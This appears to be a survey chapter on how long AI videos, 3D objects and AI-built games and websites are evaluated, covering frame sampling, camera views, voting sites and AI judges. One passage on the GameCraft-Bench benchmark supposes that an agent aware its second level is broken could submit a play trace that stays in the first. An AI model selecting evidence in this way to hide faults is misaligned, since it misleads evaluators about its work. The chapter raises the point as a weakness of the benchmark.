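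In the step that checked the damage, the software kept the answer buttons locked until the worker had moved to the damaged part and confirmed seeing it. This lock works only if researchers know where the damage is, which nobody knows for a new AI film. The researchers also barred 227 of their 736 workers for signs of carelessness, such as finishing far too fast or repeatedly contradicting everyone else on easy cases.

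AI videos may also have different faults from deliberately damaged human videos. To check whether this mattered, the researchers ranked the automatic systems by how well the systems judged short AI-made videos that people had already rated, then ranked them again on deliberately damaged ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, which is encouraging. But the check covered only clips of a few seconds and only one quality, how well a video matched its prompt.

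### What a few frames leave out

GPT-5 could not process every frame of videos this long, so the researchers used a program to split each video into clips wherever it detected a cut, and gave GPT-5 only the middle frame of each clip. This is an example of frame sampling, in which a judge is given a few still frames instead of the whole video.

Frame sampling probably explains much of GPT-5's trouble with frozen motion. Each frozen clip repeated the original's middle frame throughout. If GPT-5 received only the middle frame of each version, it got the same picture twice and could not have told a spinning dancer from a still one.

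If the pictures had been identical, GPT-5 would have been guessing and scored about 50%, but it scored 35.3%. Some of the pictures must have differed in ways that made the frozen copy look better. The program may have found cuts in different places, because it relies on changes in the picture and a frozen clip has none. A fast movement might look like a cut in the original but not in the copy, and GPT-5 would then receive an extra, blurry frame from the original. This explanation is a guess, but the score shows that a sampling method can lead a judge to prefer the faulty video, as well as hide the fault.

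Frame sampling doesn't explain GPT-5's failure on event order. Reordering the clips also reorders their middle frames, so GPT-5 received the pictures in the wrong order along with a prompt that gave the right one. It failed anyway, probably because finding the error required matching a long row of pictures against 10,000 words of description. More frames wouldn't necessarily help, since Qwen3-VL didn't need the middle-frame shortcut and still scored 50.2% on event order and 50.0% on frozen motion.

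Another approach is to have a model describe each video in words, and then to compare the descriptions with the prompt. This raised Qwen3-VL's score on replaced backgrounds from 49.7% to 73.0%, but GPT-5 did worse on most kinds of damage. On event order, the best result with either approach was 55.6%.

Evenly spaced frames are another common choice. Huang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation*, use them for an automatic judge that chooses between two versions of a video, with the versions unnamed and in random order. Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this method weakens with length. If a judge sees N evenly spaced frames from a video of T seconds, the gap between frames is T/N seconds. A flaw that lasts d seconds, where d is shorter than the gap, appears in a frame with probability:

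d × N / T

VideoScore, one of the older programs in Matsuda and colleagues' test, accepts at most 48 frames. In a one-minute video, 48 evenly spaced frames are 1.25 seconds apart, so a two-second flaw always appears in at least one of them. In a 19-minute video, the frames are about 24 seconds apart, and the same flaw has about an 8% chance of appearing in any. Motion is even harder to judge, since a judge needs at least two frames from the same shot to see whether anything moved.

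Sampling can cause problems for human judges too. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests automatic judges on a different task, comparing written answers to questions about very long videos. The researchers used the model Qwen-3.7-Plus to find key moments so that human annotators didn't have to watch everything, but the project still needed 87 hours of human work. If the model misses a moment, the annotators checking the judges may never see it.

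GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL both date from 2025, and newer models may do much better on these videos. Matsuda and colleagues also found that most systems tended to become less accurate as videos got longer, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Some evidence from October 2026 is more encouraging. On films of up to 15 minutes, the automatic judges in Diao and colleagues' benchmark ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did, excluding films that were never delivered. Ranking whole systems is easier in one respect, because mistakes about single films can cancel out.

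### Scoring a long video in parts

VBench-Long works around these limits by dividing a long video into short clips, scoring each one and combining the results. It extends VBench, a widely used set of automatic scores for clips of a few seconds. To score consistency, it also compares the clips with one another. Matsuda and colleagues note that VBench-Long assumes videos of about a minute and doesn't include human ratings of video quality.

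Averaging the scores of a video's clips can hide a bad moment, especially in a long video. Suppose a program scores a one-minute video in 12 five-second clips. Eleven clips score 90, and one, in which the lighthouse keeper's hand melts, scores 30. The average is 85, so the flaw lowers it by five points. In a 19-minute video with 228 clips, the same flaw lowers the average by about a quarter of a point. The average also stays the same if someone shuffles the clips, so it doesn't measure whether the story makes sense.

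Consistency scores have a different weakness. A video in which nothing happens is perfectly consistent. *LongForcing* reports VBench-Long scores for four methods on 30-second videos. Of these, LongLive scored highest on subject consistency (98.36) and lowest on amount of motion (38.89).

Automatic consistency scores can also disagree with people. On videos whose instructions changed every ten seconds, Zhao and colleagues measured subject consistency at 97.78 for MemFlow, 97.72 for OmniMem and 97.09 for LongLive. Human judges rating the consistency of similar videos put OmniMem far ahead and MemFlow last. The judges were also considering the scene and the style, but the automatic scores for the background were nearly tied as well. *LongForcing* compares two versions of its model that were less than one point apart on VBench-Long's total score, 82.83 against 81.87, yet people preferred the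 higher-scoring version by 72.0% to 16.2%. Half of the human cases were interactive worlds instead of ordinary videos, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Still, a one-point gap in the automatic score can apparently accompany a difference that most people notice.

Reporting a score for each segment of a long video is more useful than averaging them. Zhao and colleagues used a program that compares pictures with text to score how well each ten-second segment matched its instructions. LongLive led in the first ten seconds, with 27.51 to OmniMem's 27.43. By the last ten, every method had got worse, and OmniMem led with 24.99 to LongLive's 24.78. These gaps are small, but LongLive would have ranked first in a test that used only the opening seconds.

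*LongForcing* scores drift second by second. A program takes one frame per second and compares it with the first five seconds of the same video. Half of the drift score comes from any fall in the rating by HPSv3, a program that predicts which pictures people will like. The other half comes from three signs of decay, which are oversaturated colours, pixels at the limits of brightness, and false coloured edges. At the 59th second, the version trained on short stretches had an average drift score of 67.46, and the one trained on longer stretches had 31.91. The score shows when a video starts to deteriorate, but it would barely change if the keeper turned into a different, equally well-drawn man.

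A proof in the same paper shows how much can go missing when a judge sees only short stretches. Its subject is training, but the logic applies to scoring as well. Imagine films with three scenes, and a lamp that is on or off in each. Studio A makes these four films equally often:

- off, off, off
- off, on, on
- on, off, on
- on, on, off

Studio B makes these four equally often:

- off, off, on
- off, on, off
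- on, off, off
- on, on, on

Perfect scores on every excerpt can't guarantee a good film. In studio A's films, the lamp is always on in an even number of scenes, and in studio B's, always in an odd number. The two studios never make the same film, but a judge who sees only scenes one and two, or only scenes two and three, will find all four combinations of on and off equally often at both. No number of such excerpts would reveal a difference. The paper proves that this can happen for any length of film and any shorter excerpt. Real faults are rarely this hard to detect, since a character who changes between scenes two and nine often changes a little in between.

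*DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) is meant to assess the joins between the pieces of a long video. A program finds the cuts, picks representative frames and measures how much the colours, picture structure and movement change at each cut. It also transcribes the speech. A vision-language model then uses the frames to select which of 40 checks apply, so that a film of a landscape doesn't lose marks for bad lip-syncing. AI agents mark the video from 1 to 5 on each relevant check, and the benchmark converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

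In tests of four systems that plan and assemble longer videos, the lowest scores were for how the pieces fit together. Transitions between shots averaged 0.256 and coherence over time averaged 0.405, while following users' requests averaged 0.71. Kling's system, which lays out the whole storyboard before generating any shot, had the best transition score, but it reached only 0.356. ViMax, which generates shots separately and stitches them together, scored 0.18 on coherence over time. A single overall score would have hidden most of these differences.

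Chen and colleagues' method of combining scores may still play down some faults, because it weights each check by how confident the system is about it. As an invented example, suppose three checks score 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9, and a check for a changed face scores 0.1 with a confidence of 0.3. The plain average is 0.70, but the weighted average is 0.82. This is sensible if the low score is a mistake. But a few frames provide the least evidence about faults that stretch across many scenes, so those faults may often count least.

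The researchers also asked 14 people to rate the videos on 16 qualities, such as whether characters stayed the same and whether the plot made sense. They found the same broad weaknesses as the system, with continuity between shots among the worst. The main paper describes this agreement only in words, without a correlation, so it is hard to tell how often the system and the people agreed about individual films.

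When a video comes from a simulation, a program can check the order of events without looking at any frames. Tang and colleagues record the position and state of every object while a simulation runs, then check whether the required steps happened in the right order and ended in the right result. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.53 out of 1 for progress through the steps and completed 25.5% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra copied the shapes of the objects more accurately but completed 10.7% of the tasks. A video generated directly as pixels has no such record, so judges still have to work out what happened from the frames.

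## Comparing 3D objects and scenes through rendered views

A judge can't see every side of a 3D object at once, so they look at either still pictures of it on a screen or a version they can turn with the mouse. Each picture is a rendered view, which a computer draws as if a camera had photographed the object from one position. The evaluator chooses the number and position of the cameras, the lighting and whether to show the object's colours, and any of these choices can hide a flaw.

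### What each kind of view hides

Suppose a game studio asks two models for a cartoon fox. Both foxes look good from the front, but from behind, one is a hollow shell and the other has a second face on the back of its head. Researchers call the extra face the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. Many 3D generators learn an object's shape from an image model, and image models tend to draw things from the front. Lupaşcu, Stupariu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* that one view can't reveal the extra face, and they show their results from four sides.

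More cameras show more of an object's surface, but with diminishing returns. If N cameras are evenly spaced in a circle around the fox, no part of its sides faces more than 180/N degrees away from the nearest camera. A patch of fur that faces θ degrees away looks cos θ times as wide as it would head-on.

| Cameras in the circle | Worst angle | Apparent width of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 0% |
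| 4 | 45° | 71% |
| 6 | 30° | 87% |
| 12 | 15° | 97% |

Two cameras, one in front of the fox and one behind, can miss its flank entirely. Four cover every side reasonably well, and using twelve triples the number of pictures for a modest gain. The calculation assumes that nothing blocks the view, but the inside of the fox's mouth may be hidden from all twelve cameras, and seeing its belly requires a camera underneath.

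The fox should also be the same size in every picture, because a judge can make out more detail on a larger fox and may prefer it for that reason alone. *MVGBench* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared models that turn one picture of an object into pictures from other angles. Each model had learned from pictures taken at its own distance, height and zoom, so the objects came out at different sizes. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a 3D object to each model's pictures, aligning the objects at the same scale, and rendering them all from the same cameras.

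Lighting affects which faults show. Light from one side shades a dent in the fox's flank, but uniform light produces no shading, so a plain orange flank looks smooth even if it is dented. Some models also paint shadows onto the surface, which can look natural under a single fixed light but stay in place when the light moves.

A 3D object's surface colours can hide flaws in its shape. A model can paint toes and nostrils onto a smooth lump so that they look sculpted. A normal map can reveal this, because it replaces the object's colours with ones that show which direction each point faces. Lupaşcu and colleagues print normal maps next to their colour images. Normal maps don't show faults in the colouring, such as fur smeared across the eyes, so judges need both kinds of image.

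Rendered views of a 3D fox's finished surface don't show whether it will bend well when animated. Most 3D objects in games are meshes, which are surfaces made of small polygons. Animators want the polygons in neat rings around each knee, because a leg with a messy arrangement creases badly when it bends. A standing fox can look the same either way. Someone who knows what to look for can see the difference in a wireframe view, which draws only the edges of the polygons.

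Judges who can turn the fox themselves avoid most of the problems with fixed cameras. But two judges may then look at different sides, and a judge in a hurry may not turn it at all. A turntable video, in which the camera circles the object, shows every judge the same views.

### What voters favoured in 3D Arena

3D Arena, a public site on the AI platform Hugging Face, is the largest source of evidence about how people vote on 3D objects. Its models all generate 3D objects from the same 100 pictures of single objects. Voters see two anonymous results side by side, and can turn them, zoom in, switch to a wireframe view and see the number of polygons. The site gives them little guidance because its creator wanted people to use their own criteria. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports that 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes on 19 models between June 2024 and the end of May 2025.

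The site ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. Models that coloured their objects rated about 144 points above models that produced bare shapes, enough to win about 70% of the time. The bare shapes of one model, Hi3DGen, still rated above several coloured competitors. The 144-point gap reflects more than colour, because the models also differed in how well they made shapes.

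Voters cared much less about whether a mesh would be useful. The model InstantMesh was rated 1278 and won 63.8% of its comparisons. Another entry passed InstantMesh's objects through a program that rebuilds them with fewer, better-arranged polygons, closer to what an animator wants. It was rated 1016, won 19.2% and finished second from last. The rebuilt objects probably lost visible detail, so voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the originals. But a studio that chose a model from the top of this ranking could get objects that are difficult to animate. Ebert suggests giving each model a second rating, based on a separate vote in which people see only the wireframe and the polygon count.

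File formats made the comparison harder. Sixteen of the entries were meshes, and three were Gaussian splats, which represent an object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. The site drew splats with one program and meshes with another. Splats looked bright and vivid because their colours don't respond to light, while meshes showed light and shadow. Pictures also don't show that splats need more computing power and work with fewer animation and editing tools.

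Ebert reports that splats rated 16.6 points above meshes. That average weights each model by its votes, and LGM, the splat model with by far the most votes, rated only 1100. Counting each model once raises the gap to about 83 points. With three splat entries, neither figure reliably estimates the effect of the format. TRELLIS provides a better comparison because it was entered in both formats. Its splats rated 78 points higher than its meshes, enough to win about 61% of the time. Ebert attributes this to rendering alone, though TRELLIS may also lose some detail when it produces a mesh. Either way, the format changed one model's rating by more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

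To limit fraud, Ebert required voters to log in with a Hugging Face account, which makes it harder to vote from many fake accounts. A statistical test then compared each user's votes with the majority's and flagged anyone whose pattern had less than a one in 100,000 chance of arising by luck. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, which would make 99.62% of users authentic, although the paper gives the figure as 99.75%.

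The low number of flagged accounts is weaker evidence of honest voting than it seems. Suppose an honest voter agrees with the majority 70% of the time. The chance that such a voter disagrees ten times in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, which is just low enough to trigger a flag, so an account that always votes against the majority needs ten votes to be flagged. At least half of the site's users cast eight votes or fewer, so the test could not have caught them even if they had always voted against the majority. The test could also flag an honest animator who judged every object by its wireframe, because those votes would look like sabotage. The rankings are now old, but the effects of colour and format probably apply to any site that lets people vote on 3D objects by eye.

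### Which pictures an AI judge needs

An automatic judge usually gets still pictures of a 3D object, so its verdict depends on which pictures it gets. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested the size of this effect in *3D-DefectBench*. They work mainly at the game platform Roblox, and used 1,006 objects that two versions of its own generator, Cube, had made from short prompts. Trained people rotated each object on a screen and marked which of nine defects it had. Five defects affected the shape, such as missing or fused parts, and four affected the surface, such as blur or painted-on shadows. Five people checked each object, and a majority vote decided which defects were recorded. Two 3D artists, who had written the marking rules, also marked 129 of the objects.

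The AI judges had to find the same defects from pictures. The researchers varied three things:

- **Camera positions.** The judge saw either six views (four around the object, one from above and one from below) or one of two sets of 14 views.
- **Content of the pictures.** There were seven options, including full colour, bare shape, normal maps, maps of distance from the camera, and colour combined with one of the others.
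- **Instructions.** Four versions ranged from one sentence per defect to a detailed checklist with examples.

That makes 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 designs. Eight AI models judged all 1,006 objects under each design, in nearly 1.2 million requests.

Plain accuracy would have been a misleading score, because some defects are rare. If 20 foxes in 100 have a hole in the back, a judge that never reports a hole is right 80% of the time. The study instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

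MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of defects the judge found, TN the number of sound objects it passed, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of defects it missed. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the human labels, and guessing scores about 0. The judge that never reports a hole scores 0 under the study's convention. Another judge that reports 20 holes, ten of them correctly, is also right about 80 of the 100 foxes, but its MCC is 0.375.

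All of the five best designs used six views. The table shows their MCC, averaged over the defects and all eight judges.

| Content of the pictures | Instructions | Shape defects | Surface defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Detailed checklist | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Colour | One sentence per defect | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Colour and bare shape | Detailed checklist | 0.144 | 0.070 |
| Normal maps | Definitions with examples | 0.142 | 0.012 |
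| Colour and normal maps | Detailed rules | 0.140 | 0.055 |

Fourteen views were no better than six, which fits the arithmetic about cameras in a circle. The top designs for judging shape scored too close together to rank reliably, so Zhao and colleagues recommend the cheapest, which uses six colour views with detailed instructions. Normal maps alone did nearly as well on shape but, as expected, were useless for surface defects because they leave out colour. The advantage of colour views may be partly an artefact, because the human labellers also saw the objects in colour. A judge that sees only shape might notice a real dent that the colour hid from the labellers, and the score would count it as a false alarm.

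The choice of AI judge mattered far more than the choice of pictures. For shape defects, the gap between the best and worst judge was about 0.17, compared with 0.02 for camera positions, 0.02 for the content of the pictures and 0.01 for the instructions. But a change that helped one judge sometimes hurt another. When the experiment was repeated on 358 objects from TRELLIS with four of the judges, the recommended design was again the best of the 84 for shape, but it fell to 20th for surface defects.

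Even strong judges score low. Using the recommended design, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.215 on shape and 0.168 on surface. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the main experiments, scored 0.301 and 0.169. People don't fully agree on these defects. One person's labels, compared with the majority of the other four, scored 0.316 on shape and 0.289 on surface. The best AI judges in that test, which didn't include Astra, scored 0.259 and 0.219.

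Some of the AI judges' errors seem to come from fixed cameras. When the judges reported a missing part, the human majority agreed only 14% of the time on average. From fixed views, a judge can't tell a hidden tail from a missing one, while people could turn the object to check. This explanation is a guess, because the study can't separate errors caused by poor pictures from those caused by poor judgement.

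Such errors can change which generator is judged better. On 462 prompts that both versions of Cube had answered, the human labels showed a significant difference between the versions on six of the nine defects. GPT-5.4 and four other judges each agreed with the human labels on which version was worse for five of those six defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on only one, and Mistral Small 3.1 picked the opposite version on all six.

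Every picture in the study had a black background and perfectly even light, which may have hidden dents from the judges. The researchers expect that turntable videos, separate full-size pictures or a judge that can turn the object itself could work better, but they didn't test these.

### Judging a whole turn

Turntable videos are common in studies of 3D scenes. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) compared eight methods that take three, six or nine photos of a real place and generate views from new camera positions. Each method made a 50-frame video that circles the scene. Eleven people, two of them experts, made 959 pairwise comparisons of the videos. The two videos in each pair played in sync and in a loop, with the original photos above them and the method names hidden.

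For each pair of videos, people chose which one looked more like one solid place that keeps its shape as the camera moves, which had more realistic individual frames, and which better matched the original photos. Ties were not allowed. Separate questions are useful here because a method can make every frame look realistic while a building in the scene slowly changes shape.

The final ranking gave the question about solidity half the weight and the other two a quarter each, so a method that lost on solidity but won both others tied. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so the 959 comparisons average about 34 per pair, or 11 per pair for each number of input photos. That is enough to show large differences between methods but not small ones.

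The paper warns that human judges are drawn to sharp edges and corners, so they may prefer a crisp video with a bending background to a blurrier one that holds its shape. They can also miss an obvious change while watching something else. To counter this, Paul and colleagues told judges to put solidity first and showed them examples of sharp videos with bad geometry. This guidance probably helped, but nobody voted without it, so its effect is unknown.

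The third weakness is that people rank poorly when every output is bad, and instructions don't solve it. If two videos show a garden melting in different directions, the choice between them is close to random, but a forced vote records it as a preference. A "both bad" button would keep such votes out of the ranking.

Automatic checks of 3D consistency can give high scores to pictures that don't show a single scene. One popular score, MEt3R, uses an AI model to reconstruct a scene from the pictures, then checks whether they fit it. Paul and colleagues tested MEt3R on sets of 3 to 21 pictures. At every set size, it rated both random noise and pictures mixed from different places as more consistent than real photos of one place. The AI model produces a 3D scene from any input, even noise, and the pictures then seem to fit it.

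An older program, COLMAP, looks for the same physical points in several pictures and fails if it can't find them. The researchers built a score that counts this failure as evidence of inconsistency. With nine photos, the score's ranking of the eight methods had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ranking, compared with 0.24 for MEt3R on the larger set of scenes. COLMAP also struggles with shiny or featureless surfaces, so the score could unfairly penalize a good video of a glass building.

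Consistency alone is not enough, either. Xie and colleagues test it by dividing a model's pictures into two groups, building a 3D object from each group and measuring how much the objects differ. They point out that a set of blank white pictures would pass this test perfectly, much as a video with no motion gets a high consistency score, so they also score the quality of the pictures and whether the pictures show the right object.

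### Block buildings and game scenes

Block-building benchmarks avoid the problem of file formats. MineBench draws every model's list of blocks with the same program, so no model gains from brighter rendering. It shows voters two builds for the same prompt. VoxelBench, a similar site, also has people vote on block builds.

MineBench also lets models use a tool that places a box or line of blocks with one command. A solid wall 40 blocks long, 10 high and 2 thick takes one command instead of 800 coordinates, so models can make much larger builds than they could by listing every block. Voters may well prefer large builds, so a ranking should not mix builds made with and without the tool.

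A voter who judges a castle only from the outside can't tell whether it has rooms inside, just as a picture of the fox doesn't show its polygons. But a program can easily check the list of blocks. It could count the blocks in the towers, find any blocks that float in the air, or test whether a path leads from the gate to the throne room.

Game scenes are harder to show because they are large and full of objects that hide one another. In *SceneAgent*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that builds scenes from a library of ready-made objects, using 69 prompts such as a night-market food street and a subway station. They compared it with five other systems that used the same library and renderer. For each scene, a program placed four cameras around it, looking down at about 30°, and a fifth directly overhead, all far enough back to fit the whole scene.

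Volunteers compared two scenes at a time on a sheet of ten pictures, with five in the top row and five in the bottom. The order was random and the systems weren't named. Volunteers chose the scene that was more plausible and closer to the prompt, or said they had no preference. Of the 65 volunteers, 14 didn't finish the required 30 comparisons, which left 1,860 judgements from 51 people. SceneAgent won 76.9% of them, tied 12.7% and lost 10.3%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 83.3%.

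The sheet gives every judge the same evidence, but the pictures are small. Each view was 1,920 pixels wide, so when five share a row on a screen of that width, each is at most 384 pixels wide and has one twenty-fifth of its original area. A chair sunk halfway into the floor would be easy to miss. The camera angles also differ from a player's. A night market seen from above is mostly stall roofs, while someone walking through it sees counters, signs and any gap too narrow to pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures don't show whether a scene is physically stable or whether a player can move around it.

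The results from their AI judge, which saw the same sheets, hint at this. It called ties on 7% to 12% of comparisons when asked which scene had more plausible object positions, but on 2% or fewer when asked which better matched the prompt or was more complete. The positions may really have been similarly plausible, or the sheets may not have shown enough to tell them apart. The AI judge and the human judges both favoured SceneAgent over every competitor, but they saw the same ten pictures, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault that none of the pictures show.

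### A procedure for choosing views

1. Write down what the object is for and which flaws would make it useless. A distant tree in a game may need only one good side. The fox needs a full turn and a wireframe.
2. Put every object into the same format and draw them all with the same program, at the same size, on the same background and with the same light. If some models produce only splats, rank them separately from the meshes.
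3. Fix the cameras before looking at any results, so that nobody can pick a flattering angle. Four views around the object, one from above and one from below are a sensible start. Add close-ups for places that other parts block, and views at eye level for scenes that people will walk through.
4. Show colour and bare shape in separate pictures, and ask a separate question about each. Give wireframes to people who know how to animate.
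5. If the judges are people, let them turn the object or play a turntable video, and record whether they saw the whole turn before voting.
6. Test the views on deliberately damaged copies, as Matsuda and colleagues did with long videos. Cut a hole in the back of some objects, flatten a leg on others and add a second face to the rest. If judges often miss the hole, add or move a camera and test again.
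7. Let judges say that both objects are bad, and publish the cameras, the lighting and the pictures alongside the ranking.

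## Comparing games and websites that have to be used

Suppose two models get the prompt "make a platform game about a frog crossing a pond". In a screenshot, the first game has painted reeds and a sunset, and the second has a green square on a plain blue background. But the frog in the first game falls through the first lily pad, so nobody can get past the opening screen. In the second game, the square jumps and lands properly, and there are three ponds to cross. People who vote from the screenshots will probably still choose the first game.

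Similarly, a screenshot of a bakery's website shows an "Order" button, but not whether the button responds or whether the order page exists. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other faults that appear only during play, such as enemies that never move, goals the player can't reach and scenes that become unreadable once the action starts.

These faults are common. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) had AI agents build complete games in five game engines, the programs studios use to build and run games. Its hidden evaluator accepts a game only if it works when played. The agents earned most of the points for fitting a game's parts together but usually under half of those for gameplay, and their games reached the ending in only 16% of runs. Engineers working with coding agents scored near the maximum, so the games could be built.

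The choice of engine also affected the ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.14 to 0.62 between pairs of engines. Results from only one engine may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same agents would do in another.

### From reading the code to playing the game

An evaluator can give a judge anything from the source code to the running game. The table shows what each kind of evidence reveals about the frog game.

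| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | Whether there are rules for jumping and landing | Whether the rules work and how the game looks |
| One screenshot | Whether the pond looks good | Whether anything moves |
| Screenshots over time | Whether the screen changes after a key press | Whatever happens between the pictures |
| Recorded video | How the frog moves along one route | Faults elsewhere in the game |
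| Use by an AI agent | How the game reacts to choices made during play | Parts that the agent lacks the time or skill to reach |
| Use by a person | All of that, and whether the game is fun | Parts that the person doesn't try |

Earlier studies found that even programmers often misjudge code they haven't run, so *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform for comparing AI-written programs, lets voters run and use each result.

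### When automated tests favour worse pages

Developers normally check a website with automated tests, where a program clicks the buttons and confirms that the page responds. For creative work, these tests can do more harm than good. *Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026) studied explorable explanations, web pages that teach an idea by letting the reader change something and watch the result. A page about sorting might let the reader shuffle bars and step through the algorithm.

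Six AI models made 2,497 of these pages on 127 topics in computer science. Six raters with training in the subject scored a random sample of 166 pages, with two raters for each page. Wang and colleagues compared these scores with the results of three automatic methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests that operated the controls on each page. In the second, a vision-language model scored screenshots of each page's first and last states. The third, which the researchers developed, mapped a page's states, such as "ready", "sorting" and "paused", and the actions that lead from one to another, and scored how closely this map matched an ideal one for the topic.

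The screenshot scores had a correlation of 0.584 with the human ratings, and the maps had a correlation of 0.696. The correlation for the automated tests was −0.598, so pages that did better on the tests tended to get lower ratings from people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to brittle tests that penalise complicated pages. For example, a page with ten sliders has more chances to fail a test than a worse page with one button. A language model wrote these tests, and careful engineers might write sturdier ones, so the result doesn't show that automated testing in general is a poor way to judge pages.

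The result for the maps is also less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers chose the formula's weights to match human ratings on part of their data. They also made a second set of pages with misleading surface features, such as attractive visuals paired with weak interaction. On that set, none of the three methods correlated significantly with human ratings of interactivity. The maps came from the code, so they could also include actions that fail when someone tries them.

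### Screenshots during use

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1,825 tasks, which include making websites, small games and simulations. A program opens each result in a browser, performs a scripted interaction and takes a screenshot before, during and after it. An AI judge gets the screenshots, the request, the model's whole answer and a checklist of ten items, five about appearance and behaviour and five about the code.

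To check the judge, experienced web engineers scored six models' answers to 280 requests. The researchers counted how often the judge and the engineers put a pair of answers in the same order. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the engineers' order on 87.10% of pairs with one screenshot and 90.95% with several. OpenAI's o4-mini also improved, from 76.25% to 79.41%.

Screenshots didn't help every judge. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with the engineers on 72.41% of pairs with no screenshots, 68.08% with one and 71.34% with several. It may not have been good enough at reading them to benefit. In a separate comparison, Gemini agreed with the engineers more often when it had only the code (79.06% of pairs) than when it had only the screenshots (74.94%).

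Three screenshots can confirm that a menu opens, but they can't cover a ten-minute game. The paper acknowledges that separate screenshots may miss faults in long interactions, such as multi-step forms or game physics. Every model scored lowest on the most interactive tasks, so screenshots provide the least evidence on the tasks where the models most need checking.

### Recording a page in motion

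A video shows what happens between screenshots. In *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a model gets a screen recording of a web page and the page's images, and has to recreate the page. A program then scrolls through the new page, moves the pointer over elements that react to it, and records the result. An AI judge marks the recording and the code against 32 to 248 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a button changes colour when the pointer is over it.

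Dai and colleagues tested which evidence the judge needs. Five interface design experts compared pairs of recreated pages for 50 of the recordings and chose the page that better matched the original. The table shows the average rate at which three AI judges agreed with the experts.

| Evidence | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
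| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

Video was more useful than code, perhaps because a judge that sees only the code can give a high score to a page that turns out blank. But without the checks, judges given both did slightly worse than judges given only the video, so extra evidence seems to help only if the judge knows what to look for.

The paper's headline figure of 96% agreement (48 of 50 comparisons) comes from one judge, Kimi K2.5, given the code, the video and the checks. It was the best result among 18 combinations of judge, evidence and checks, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new pages. WebVR's comparisons are also easier to judge than most creative work, because the original recording serves as a model answer and the experts were judging resemblance more than taste.

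The recordings were most useful for finding weaknesses that a screenshot would not show. The 19 models in the benchmark averaged 72.57 out of 100 for the overall look of their pages but only 38.44 for interaction and motion. The program only scrolls and hovers, though, so a broken order form could still get full marks.

### Replaying the maker's own demonstration

Scrolling works on any web page, but every game has its own controls and goals, so a fixed script can't play them all. GameCraft-Bench (Luo et al.) therefore has each AI agent submit instructions for playing the game it made.

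The benchmark has 140 requests for two-dimensional games, from platformers to visual novels. The agent builds a game in Godot, a free game engine, and supplies one or more interaction traces, which are timed lists of key presses and mouse movements. If the game doesn't start or no trace is readable, the score is zero. Otherwise, a program starts the game, replays each trace, films the screen and samples two frames per second. An AI judge scores the frames against a rubric that the agent never sees. The formula is:

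score = 0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × content + 0.15 × visual clarity + 0.35 × art and presentation

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 41.46 out of 100. It did better on mechanics (55.34) than on art and presentation (36.86). Mechanics directly accounts for only 15 points of the total, so the painted frog game could score zero for mechanics and still get 85 if it earned full marks for everything else. In practice it would score much lower, because the later content never appears if the frog doesn't get past the first lily pad.

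Replay means the judge doesn't have to work out how to play, but it lets the agent that made the game choose the evidence. An agent that knows its second level is broken could submit a trace that stays in the first. The hidden rubric limits this, since the game gets few marks for content that the video doesn't show, but the game loses no marks for faults outside the demonstrated route. Agents can also score poorly because they fail to supply a valid trace, even if their games are good. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2.15 largely for this reason, so its score is weak evidence of how good its games are.

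The judge gets only two frames per second, so it can miss brief faults, as it can in a long video. It also gets no sound, which matters for rhythm and horror games, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the games are fun.

The judge's scores barely changed when it judged the same evidence ten times, but it was less certain that they agreed with people's scores. In a small check on three types of game made by one agent, people gave an average of 22.69 and the judge gave 26.02. The gap was widest for idle games, which mostly play themselves, where people gave 32.89 and the judge gave 41.65.

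### Interaction-as-a-Judge

An AI agent that operates the game or website itself doesn't depend on the route its maker chose. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether this makes AI judges agree more with people.

Their human verdicts came from Code Arena, a voting site run by the company Arena, also known as LMArena. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, a user requests an app, two unnamed models build it, and the user tries both versions and votes. The site asks voters to consider each app's design and whether the app works, is easy to use and matches the request.

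Chi and colleagues collected 6,858 pairs of websites from July 2026, including 1,288 pairs of games. They kept only pairs in which both sites built successfully and the user had picked a winner after one to ten minutes. For each site, GPT-5.6 Luna then performed up to 30 actions, such as clicking a button, dragging an object or holding a key. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the actions:

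- **Step by step.** The agent gets a new screenshot after every action and then decides what to do next. This is the most flexible method and the most expensive.
- **Planned in advance.** The agent gets the code and one screenshot and writes the whole list of actions at once, so it can't react if something unexpected happens.
- **At random.** A simple program clicks visible buttons and types in text boxes. In games it presses random keys and clicks random spots.

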